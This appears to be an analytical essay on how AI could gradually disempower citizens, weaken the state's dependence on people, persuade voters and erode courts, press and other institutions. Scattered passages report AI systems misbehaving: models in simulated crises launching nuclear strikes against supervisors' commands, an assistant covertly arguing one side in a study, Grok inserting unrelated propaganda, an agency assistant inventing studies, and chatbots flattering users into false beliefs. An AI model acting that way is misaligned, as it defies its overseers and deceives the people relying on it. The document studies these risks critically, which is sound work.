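### Police and soldiers who can refuse

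Tax figures understate people's leverage over the state. Police officers and soldiers are a small part of the workforce, but no government has been able to rule without them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this dependence limits governments. A government can't badly mistreat its security forces, or the communities it recruits them from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd.

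With automated forces, a government could stop depending on soldiers' agreement, and it would then have less to fear from the soldiers' families and neighbours. AI surveillance might also let it stop protests before they start. This would weaken the threat of revolt that restrains even dictators.

The best-known case of a military officer departing from procedure occurred in September 1983, when Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to report such attacks to his superiors, judged the warning to be false and reported it as such. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight on clouds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether automated weapons systems could leave room for such disobedience, and whether anyone should build them if they could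 not. Petrov was correcting a machine's mistake rather than refusing to attack fellow citizens, but both depend on a person who is free to disobey.

Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the training would decide which orders counted as unlawful, and could change those criteria with an update. Human soldiers can each decide whether to obey, while copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. Disobedience by AI could also be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulated crises in which language models from 2024 and early 2025 launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands.

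A government would have to automate both its economy and its security forces to become independent of people. A government that automated only its economy would still need its soldiers' consent, while one that automated only its security forces could repress people more easily but would still need their labor.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, compare a future AI economy to states that already get most of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. In their view, powerful organizations invest in people because people bring them revenue or can threaten their hold on power. Income from oil weakens the first reason. Income from AI, which doesn't run out as oil does, could weaken both because AI can also replace soldiers and officials.

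Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can confuse the effect of oil with older differences between countries. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect had changed in the 1970s, when governments captured the large share of profit that foreign companies had kept. After that, they argued, oil made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies.

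If Haber and Menaldo are right, a government's independence from taxpayers matters less than Drago and Laine suppose, and the argument about AI loses its main historical support. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI depends on who collects its profits. An AI industry that paid most of its profits to foreign shareholders might reduce a government's dependence on its citizens less than one the government owned or taxed heavily. Andersen and Ross's finding also concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it offers less support for the claim that established democracies would decay.

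Other research suggests that a country's existing institutions matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. It now has a national investment fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen.

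Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people lived in extreme poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt lead rulers to share their wealth. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would protect people from a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

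One proposed warning sign is a change in where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Norwegians still control their government despite its oil revenue, so a change in revenue would be a reason to check whether citizens were losing influence, but would not establish that they had.

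Oil states are an imperfect comparison for two reasons. They still need human officials and soldiers, so their history can't show what happens when a government needs nobody. They also sell their oil to foreigners, most of whom earn wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no outside customers would be left to support the economy. Drago and Laine reply that demand could come from the goals of the powerful, such as military strength or settling Mars.

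### Who would own the capital?

The end of human wages would not by itself transfer wealth from people to AI systems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that people own the companies, land and computers that would produce the income. If AI systems also earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, who could use highly capable AI advisers to invest it.

He then considers what would happen if the law did allow AI systems to earn money. Developers could quickly produce more copies of a useful system, and the copies would compete until each earned barely enough to pay for its computing power, with little left to save. If they did earn more, governments could tax that income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people. A state could also give every citizen a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that it wouldn't have to vote them new money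 every year.

An illustrative example shows how strong this argument is, and why Davidson still expects great inequality. Suppose that the economy grows tenfold and that capital's share of income rises from 40 to 100 per cent. Total income from capital is then 25 times as large. If each household keeps its share of the capital, the results are:

| Household | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
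| No savings | $60,000 from wages | $0 |
| Small savings | $60,000 from wages, $2,000 from capital | $50,000 |
| Large fortune | $1 million from capital | $25 million |

The household with small savings could live on its returns, although its share of national income would fall by about 92 per cent, but the one with no savings would need help. A tax of a few per cent could fund that help many times over, so the main difficulty would be political.

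Kulveit replied that people may not be able to keep their share. In a fast-changing economy, the assets people own may not be the ones that gain value. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the example of English landowners, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out far richer. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in several leading AI companies at the time. Another commenter pointed out that legal limits on investing would restrict AI investors at least as much as human ones. Davidson concluded that these limits would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, the outcome he already expected.

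Kulveit also argued that property and taxation both rely on the state, so people without wages would depend on it more. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. The co-author gave a stronger reply, which was that a worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but a person who lives only on investments and loses them may starve. Wages therefore protect people when other protections fail, even in a country where property is normally safe.

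The claim that AI systems could never save is also open to doubt. Some firms earn more than their costs despite competition and use the profit to grow. A company run by AI might also record spending on its own goals as a business expense, which would make that spending hard to tax. Davidson found this an interesting way for the economy to shift towards the goals of AI systems. The shift would matter most if the systems were misaligned, since an aligned system would spend the money as its owners wished.

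Governments could solve much of the problem through taxation if they wanted to. Drago and Laine fear that a country which taxed its AI companies to support its citizens would fall behind others, but how far behind would depend on how much the tax slowed its growth. It is harder to explain why a government that no longer needed its citizens would keep paying them. The need to win elections might be reason enough, as it is for governments that pay pensions today. If elections could no longer remove leaders from office, those leaders could keep the money.

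### Would permanent rule by a few be existential?

Davidson therefore expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to rule over everyone else. Greaves's expected-value test can classify this outcome without settling whose influence counts as humanity's. On the earlier invented scale, the future is worth 100 now. Suppose it would be worth 80 under generous rulers, 30 under indifferent ones and 5 under cruel ones, with chances of 20, 50 and 30 per cent respectively. The expected value after the takeover is 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 5, or 32.5. The loss is about two thirds, which passes the 50 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one. If the chances were 60, 25 and 15 per cent instead, the expected value would be about 56, and the loss of about 44 per cent would be below both thresholds.

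Generous rulers could still be wrong about important things. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, warns that labour-replacing AI would further entrench existing powers and leave less room for social change. Many reforms began with people who had no office or fortune but could strike, protest or refuse to cooperate. If nobody outside the ruling group could do this effectively, the rulers' early mistakes might never be corrected. Someone who expects much future moral progress should therefore place a low value on rule by an oligarchy, even one that keeps people comfortable.

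Extinction would be a further step. Giving 8 billion people $10,000 a year each would cost $80 trillion, less than 1 per cent of a world economy a hundred times larger than today's. Davidson thinks keeping everyone alive would be cheap enough for even mildly generous rulers. Kulveit's co-author thinks some rulers might prefer to spend the resources on something they considered better, such as AI successors modelled on the best human qualities. Everyone's survival would then depend on what a few rulers preferred. This assumes that their rule is permanent, which needs a separate argument.

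### The labour market in late 2026

The American economy still needs most of its workers, although it seems to need fewer white-collar workers than past trends would suggest. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. By their estimate, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

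The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

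Estimates of missing jobs also depend heavily on the choice of trend and industries. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* put the shortfall in a similar group of industries at about 3 million. He is the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, so even closely connected researchers can reach estimates that differ by a factor of two.

If the dependence argument is right, production will continue without workers, so output is more relevant to it than the number of jobs. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the main white-collar industries produce over 40 per cent of US GDP with 20 per cent of the country's workers. Their output kept growing over the previous three years even as their employment shrank. But in *Frozen job ladder*, economists at the Canadian bank RBC caution that it is too early to blame AI for a lasting change. The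 latest annual productivity growth rate they cite was 0.8 per cent, compared with more than 3 per cent when computers and the internet were spreading.

The jobs report for November 2026 was similarly hard to interpret. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the country lost 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly wages had risen by 3 per cent in a year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in the article, called the report "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wanted a job already had one. On his reading, employers were short of workers, the opposite of what the dependence argument predicts.

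By a rough calculation, these figures fall far short of the condition the argument depends on. If 32 million white-collar jobs are a fifth of the total, the missing 1.5 million equal slightly less than 1 per cent of all jobs. Even if AI had caused the whole gap, and each missing job would have paid twice the average wage, the lost pay would be about 2 per cent of all wages. That would lower labour's share of GDP from 60 per cent to about 59. Many of those affected also found work elsewhere. Labour's share would have to fall by tens of percentage points for wages to matter as little as they do in the strike example, and governments would also have to replace most of their officials and soldiers.

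Some policymakers want to preserve workers' bargaining power. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should maintain full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI to create work in care, education and public services. These jobs would give people income and better offers elsewhere, as Sperling hopes, but they would do less to make the state depend on its citizens, because the state would fund them with revenue that didn't come from citizens' work.

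The employment figures are much weaker evidence about the future than about the present. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so an economist who saw only the first few years could easily mistake it for the scenario in which wages rise forever.

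## How institutions lose the ability to correct mistakes

People who have lost bargaining power as workers can still sue, vote, publish and protest. These remedies work only if a society can find out that something is wrong and act on it. If AI also weakens courts, universities, the press and elections, a harm that people could have reversed may last much longer.

### From a harm to a remedy

Correcting a social harm usually takes four steps. Someone notices it, and people gather evidence that others believe. Then a court, legislature or electorate decides to stop the harm, and officials enforce the decision. AI could weaken or strengthen each step.

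| Step | How AI could weaken it | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Patients learn that an insurer refused their claims, but not that a program refused thousands of others for the same bad reason | A regulator uses AI to search a million complaints for a common cause |
| Gather evidence and believe it | Forged documents are so common that officials can dismiss genuine ones as fakes | A chatbot patiently answers each doubt a sceptical reader has about the evidence |
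| Decide | Judges or legislators adopt a system's recommendation without arguing about it | People who can't afford a lawyer get help in bringing a case |
| Enforce | An agency has no staff who could carry out the ruling without the system that caused the harm | Engineers correct one rule, and the correction reaches every case overnight |

These steps matter most when review inside an organization has already failed, as it had in the Robodebt case.

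Small weaknesses in each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of working in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all four work is 41 per cent, and a harm lasts about two and a half years on average. If each step's chance falls to 60 per cent, the combined chance is 13 per cent, and the average harm lasts nearly eight years. The harm is eventually corrected in both cases. It becomes permanent only if the chance of completing all four steps falls to zero or very near it.

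### Harms that leave no incident to investigate

Harm is hardest to notice when no single event caused it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a safety team that checked the replies one at a time would approve them all. Over several months, however, the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

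Li and colleagues turn to social media because researchers have studied its effects on daily users for much longer than AI's. In 2021, William Brady and colleagues found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it later. Each post could be acceptable on its own even as the feedback changed how people behaved. Averages can also hide harm. A 2020 study of adolescents by Ine Beyens and colleagues found that social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower for others, and no difference for the rest.

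Li and colleagues hypothesize that chatbots might have stronger effects than social media feeds, but they don't claim to have measured the difference. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection. A chatbot can also ask questions, remember the answers in later sessions if memory is switched on, and use what it learned about a user's marriage when advising them about their job.

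The comparison between chatbots and social media is imperfect. In the outrage study, other users supplied the feedback, but a chatbot conversation usually has only one human reader, so outrage can't spread from user to user in the same way. Chatbots may be worse than social media in one respect, because their conversations are private and outsiders can't see harm as easily.

Trials of chatbots have also given mixed results. Cathy Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found no significant differences between the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found in a three-week experiment that repeatedly using a chatbot that flattered its users affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions.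 Other research found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

Social media is a reasonable precedent for harm that builds up through daily use before anyone can measure it, but a poor one for permanent harm. People noticed its effects, researchers studied them, and none of the findings Li and colleagues cite concerns damage that a society could not undo.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

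Noticing a harm achieves little if most people can be talked out of believing the evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI persuasion so far, three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant spent an average of nine minutes discussing one of 707 political issues with an AI model instructed to change their mind. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

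Talking to the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Reading a 200-word message written by AI shifted them by about 7. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence worked much better, making them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training for persuasion also allowed a small model that anyone can download to match or beat a version of GPT-4o, so this ability will not stay with a few large companies.

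The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive methods would move people by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation. Of these, 30 per cent, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

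The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to state many facts may simply get more of them wrong. If so, more accurate models could be just as persuasive, but a developer who cared only about persuasion would have little reason to build them.

These experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do by choice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant with web search and voice input and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one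 group, the assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would have changed about 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation about 21 per cent. The 1 per cent estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect at any point and no sign that one was growing.

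The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. If that effect faded as quickly as in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the effect of the secret campaign.

Secret persuasion failed partly because there were few opportunities for it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never came across the subject. Even those who did changed their views only slightly, since a passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is much less persuasive than nine minutes of argument.

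Users exposed to secret persuasion were also more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, although they reported trusting it just as much. A company that wanted larger effects would have to argue more openly, which would make it easier to catch. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and the behaviour was obvious enough to become a news story. Outside auditors could look for subtler changes by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

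The researchers told the assistant to be restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could drop that restraint and also train a model to persuade. But the experiment used an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, so persuasion during a heated election would probably be harder.

Few people seem to ask chatbots about elections. In late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent users asked for a voting recommendation. Even a small effect could decide a very close race. If a third of voters used the same chatbot, and secret persuasion moved 1 per cent of them from one side to the other, the favoured side's share of the vote would rise by a third of a percentage point. That would be enough to overturn a lead of less than two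 thirds of a point.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people do, such as giving money to a cause, again in conversations that researchers arranged. None of these experiments tested forged recordings or fake news sites during a campaign, and these could do damage without any conversation.

The same persuasive ability can help people accept good evidence. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Whether chatbots make correction harder therefore depends mainly on what their owners want them to argue and on whether people choose to talk to them. On present evidence, a secret campaign through one chatbot would not stop a country from recognizing a serious harm. But most of this evidence comes from countries where people can check a chatbot's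 claims against other chatbots and a free press.

### Ideas that no longer need healthy followers

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process than persuasion. They treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and beliefs that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and methods of settling disputes do. Others harm the people who hold them, as parasites do, but even these have needed people to pass them on. A belief that led its followers to starve or stop having children would eventually run out of followers, and a society that adopted it would lose out to its neighbours. AI could remove this limit, because AI systems can produce and spread ideas without being harmed by them.

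A simple model, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose that every 100 members of a destructive movement recruit 10 people a year, while the movement's practices kill or ruin 15 of every 100 members. Membership shrinks by 5 per cent a year and halves in about 14 years. Now suppose that AI accounts recruit 10,000 people a year instead, regardless of the movement's size. Membership then settles at about 67,000, and the movement kills or ruins 10,000 people a year for as long as the accounts keep running.

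Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Societies slowly learned to be wary of junk email and online propaganda, but AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. AI can also help preserve ideas. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney persisted partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

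In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that culture has had to keep people productive and alive, and that this limit would weaken once AI did the work. But he argues that even if AI systems wrote every song and news story, people would still be the audience and choose which ones to pay for, and most people have a strong instinct to stay alive. Those whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were doing well. He does not consider this argument decisive, and he thinks very anti-human cultures could develop if people had also lost their wealth and legal protections.

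A commenter, apparently Kulveit, objected that culture largely determines what buyers want. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, they will also shape the preferences meant to keep them in check. Money offers limited protection, since poorly paid people running anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan can already influence the opinions of very rich Americans. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture, and so would still control what shaped their preferences.

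Another commenter gave the example of the French court, which read Voltaire even though his ideas threatened it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI would make good writing plentiful. Even if people on humanity's side paid for only 1 per cent of AI-written content, that content might be almost as engaging as the rest, and readers who preferred its message could choose it.

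The evidence so far supports parts of both positions. Participants in the American field experiment became less willing to use an assistant that seemed to push a view, as Davidson would predict. But the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave high ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs. People seem better at rejecting influence they dislike than influence they enjoy. The cultural argument is strongest for ideas people enjoy, because an electorate won't try to correct a change it has come to want.

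### Courts, universities and the press

Even if people agree that something is wrong, they need institutions that can decide what to do about it. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, higher education and a free press. They use "institutions" to mean the shared rules and purposes that make organizations such as courts and newspapers work. They think institutions last because the people inside them pass on knowledge, argue about the rules and gradually change them. They describe three ways AI interferes with this.

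Hartzog and Silbey conclude that an institution loses whether AI does a job well or badly. People lose their expertise when AI does the job well, and someone has to find and repair the mistakes when it doesn't.

AI also removes opportunities for people to object. When a program decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, its designers have made a moral choice, but patients and staff may never see the rule, so they cannot argue about it. Hartzog and Silbey add that a program has no job to lose and no reason to challenge its superiors. Replacing staff with programs would therefore leave institutions with fewer whistleblowers and fewer people like Stanislav Petrov, who doubted a false warning of nuclear attack.

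Finally, AI isolates people. Colleagues who consult an agreeable chatbot instead of one another get less practice at handling disagreement, and may lose respect for each other. In a survey that Hartzog and Silbey cite, 42 per cent of people who had received low-quality AI-generated work from a colleague came to trust that colleague less.

Hartzog and Silbey's examples come mostly from the United States in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, set up under President Trump, used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine records that agencies had deliberately kept apart. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration reported that its AI assistant, Elsa, made up studies. In the first case, political leaders chose to use AI this way, and they might have weakened the same agencies without it. In the second, better systems could reduce the problem. Neither example establishes the stronger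 claim that AI destroys institutions even when people use it well. Hartzog and Silbey also rely on claims that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which no longer hold for newer systems.

The law school dean Andrew Perlman raises a different objection in a response whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, though they never state their standard. Courts are often slow and expensive. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help at all. AI might therefore bring more injustices before a judge, even if it made courts worse in other ways.

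The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in 2026, finds Perlman's question useful but partly beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about how institutions work, not only what they produce. He adds that the decline they describe began before AI, and that AI is speeding it up. Public trust had been falling for years, and staff had stopped accepting the usual roles and rules, as in a 2020 revolt at the *New York Times*.

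According to Horwitz, the two sides disagree because Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits for each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as calling for precaution on the grounds that losing these institutions would be catastrophic and irreversible. The case for precaution is much weaker if institutions can be rebuilt, and Hartzog and Silbey offer little evidence that they can't. Countries have restored courts and a free press after dictatorships, although they could draw on foreign examples and people's memories of how such institutions worked.

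Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose that public bodies use AI only where a named person remains accountable and the staff who work with the system can check it. Hartzog and Silbey consider this more hopeful proposal but doubt that organizations under pressure to save money would keep to such rules. Their doubt is reasonable, but it implies that the damage results from how organizations adopt AI and is not an unavoidable effect of the technology.

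### How fast could institutions lose their capacity?

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to quantify this kind of decline. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger dangers. Sahoo expects it to worsen when AI systems select information for its ability to hold attention. Governments would rush from one crisis to the next, and experts in prevention would leave or move to emergency work. AI systems would take over more decisions because people seemed too slow, and would keep applying the values of the year they were programmed.

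The central equation describes an institution's capacity, C, to challenge and change what AI systems recommend:

C<sub>t+1</sub> = C<sub>t</sub> × (1 − δD<sub>t</sub> − αU<sub>t</sub>)

D is the share of decisions the institution has delegated to AI, and U is 1 in years when people's own skills go unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss from full delegation, at 8 per cent and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 9 per cent. The table shows what these rates imply if nothing else changes.

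| Situation | Annual loss | Half of capacity gone after | Capacity left after 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of decisions delegated, skills in use | 4% | 17 years | 48% |
| All decisions delegated, skills in use | 8% | 8.3 years | 22% |
| All decisions delegated, skills unused | 17% | 3.7 years | 3% |

Sahoo estimates that institutions pass a point of no return after about 18 years. By then, their capacity could have fallen to between 3 and 22 per cent of its original level, depending on whether people still use their skills. The estimate ranges from 8 to 50 years when the assumed rates are lower or higher.

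The sources Sahoo cites do not support the two rates. The paper cites a 2009 article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for the claim that complex mental skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice, but that article concerns how people remember words for a few seconds. It cites an article about superintelligence and corporate capitalism for the effects of staff succession. It also credits a 1989 book with measuring an 8 per cent annual loss of capability after the privatization of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

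The paper also mistakenly cites a loss of 10 to 15 per cent a month in people's ability to correct an AI system as support for a loss of 10 to 15 per cent a year. Compounded over twelve months, the monthly rates would produce a loss of 72 to 86 per cent.

As a historical test, Sahoo also reports that American federal spending on prevention fell after the 2008 financial crisis, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than 6 per cent of that. Even if the dollar figures are correct, spending fell by less than 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an institution would take about 24 years to lose half its capacity, not 8. Spending is also only a rough measure of what an institution can do.

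A more basic problem is that capacity in this equation can never rise. Sahoo finds that the point of no return exists at every rate tested, but the equation guarantees decline as long as people delegate anything. Suppose instead that an institution restores 5 per cent of its missing capacity each year by training new staff. Capacity would then settle at about 38 per cent of its original level with an annual loss of 8 per cent, and at about 23 per cent with a loss of 17 per cent. Both results are bad, but neither institution loses all its capacity, and either could regain more by training more people.

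Sahoo argues that institutions would not pay for this training because a cheaper AI system would always look like a better investment than rebuilding human skill. Sahoo therefore proposes protected budgets for prevention and a legal requirement that people make certain important decisions themselves. These measures would keep some training going even when it looked wasteful. The equation does not account for whether governments would adopt them in time, which is a political question.

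## Whether harms reinforce each other or provoke correction

A country whose courts are failing may still have a free press, honest elections and a prosperous workforce, all of which can help repair the courts. A gradual harm is more dangerous if it also damages the institutions that would otherwise correct it. The accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment therefore both depend on damage in one part of society causing damage in other parts faster than people repair it.

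### Why checks and balances might fail

Governments regulate companies, public opinion influences governments, and customers can abandon a company they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why such checks may not stop people from losing influence to AI.

The economy, the state and culture can influence each other for or against human values, so each link between them can spread a harm or help correct it. Customers can use their money to change how a company behaves, but the company can also use its money to change laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

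| Link | Spreading a harm | Correcting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | AI companies lobby against rules that would limit them | Businesses that need fair courts press the government to protect them |
| Economy to culture | An AI company that owns a social media site promotes flattering views of AI | Readers pay for journalism that investigates AI companies |
| State to economy | A government lets AI systems own assets and sign contracts without human approval | A government taxes AI profits to support people who lose their jobs |
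| State to culture | Schools teach children to defer to AI | Schools teach children to check what AI tells them |
| Culture to state | Voters come to see human officials as a nuisance | Voters elect candidates who promise stronger oversight |
| Culture to economy | People feel embarrassed to hire a human when AI is cheaper | A stigma against an AI company makes it hard to recruit staff |

Neutrality doesn't favour either column of examples. It only means that nobody can assume a healthy system will rescue a damaged one.

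Another reason is that using one system to restrain another may shift the burden onto the first. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of redistribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical worker pays $15,000 a year more in tax than she receives from the state. A government that drove 10,000 of its critics out of work would lose $150 million a year. Now suppose AI does the work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen $30,000 a year. It could punish the same 10,000 critics by stopping their payments, which would save it $300 million a year. The payments solve an economic problem, but they leave citizens financially dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

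Protecting culture can create a similar problem. A government that restricts manipulative AI content gains power over what people may say and read. Voters could limit that power by making more decisions themselves, but if manipulative content had already changed their opinions, more direct democracy would increase the damage.

Shifting a burden doesn't always increase the danger. Redistribution is worthwhile if the government is more dependable than the labour market, and a redistribution scheme can be designed to limit how much people depend on the state. For example, Davidson suggests giving every citizen a sum to invest. Officials would then have no yearly payment to withhold, although they could still confiscate the investments.

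Kulveit and colleagues also argue that similar incentives operate in every system. AI companies resist regulation to protect their future profits. States compete in AI research for wealth and security. Some people try to reduce the stigma against close relationships with AI. These efforts can push in the same direction without anyone coordinating them.

The argument depends most on this third claim, because it explains why the links would spread more harm than they corrected. Kulveit and colleagues also rely partly on it to answer the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would spend some of those profits on influencing the voters and the state. If the companies succeeded, they would have more to spend the next time.

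### How much reinforcement is too much?

A simple calculation makes the condition precise. Suppose that one unit of harm causes *g* further units, after people have repaired what they can. Those cause *g*<sup>2</sup> more, and so on:

total harm = 1 + g + g<sup>2</sup> + g<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − g)

The total is 2 if *g* is 0.5, 5 if it is 0.8, and 20 if it is 0.95. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A real society has only so much to lose, so in that case harm keeps growing until something lowers *g* or there is little left to damage.

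When *g* is close to 1, a small change in how much harm people repair can greatly change the total. Suppose each unit of harm would cause 1.6 further units if nobody repaired anything. If people repair half of those, *g* is 0.8 and one initial unit of harm leads to a total of 5. If they repair only 40 per cent, *g* is 0.96 and the total is 25. Weaker courts or newspapers could therefore multiply the harm from other sources while doing little visible harm of their own.

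For harms to sustain each other, harm that spreads from one area to another must also cause enough new harm in the first. Suppose one unit of economic harm causes two units of political harm, but each unit of political harm causes only 0.3 units of economic harm. The original unit then leads to 0.6 units of new economic harm, and the process dies out after 7.5 units of economic and political harm combined. It would continue without limit if each unit of political harm caused at least 0.5 units of economic harm. The argument therefore needs evidence both that rich companies influence governments and that the resulting policies enrich those companies enough to keep the process going.

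Nobody has estimated *g* for the harms of AI, and doing so would be very difficult. Researchers would need a common unit for unlike harms, such as lost jobs and weakened courts. They would also have to work out how much further damage a harm in one domain causes in others, and how much people would repair. If similar incentives operate in every domain, several could deteriorate together without affecting one another. An analyst who mistook that pattern for spreading damage would overestimate *g*.

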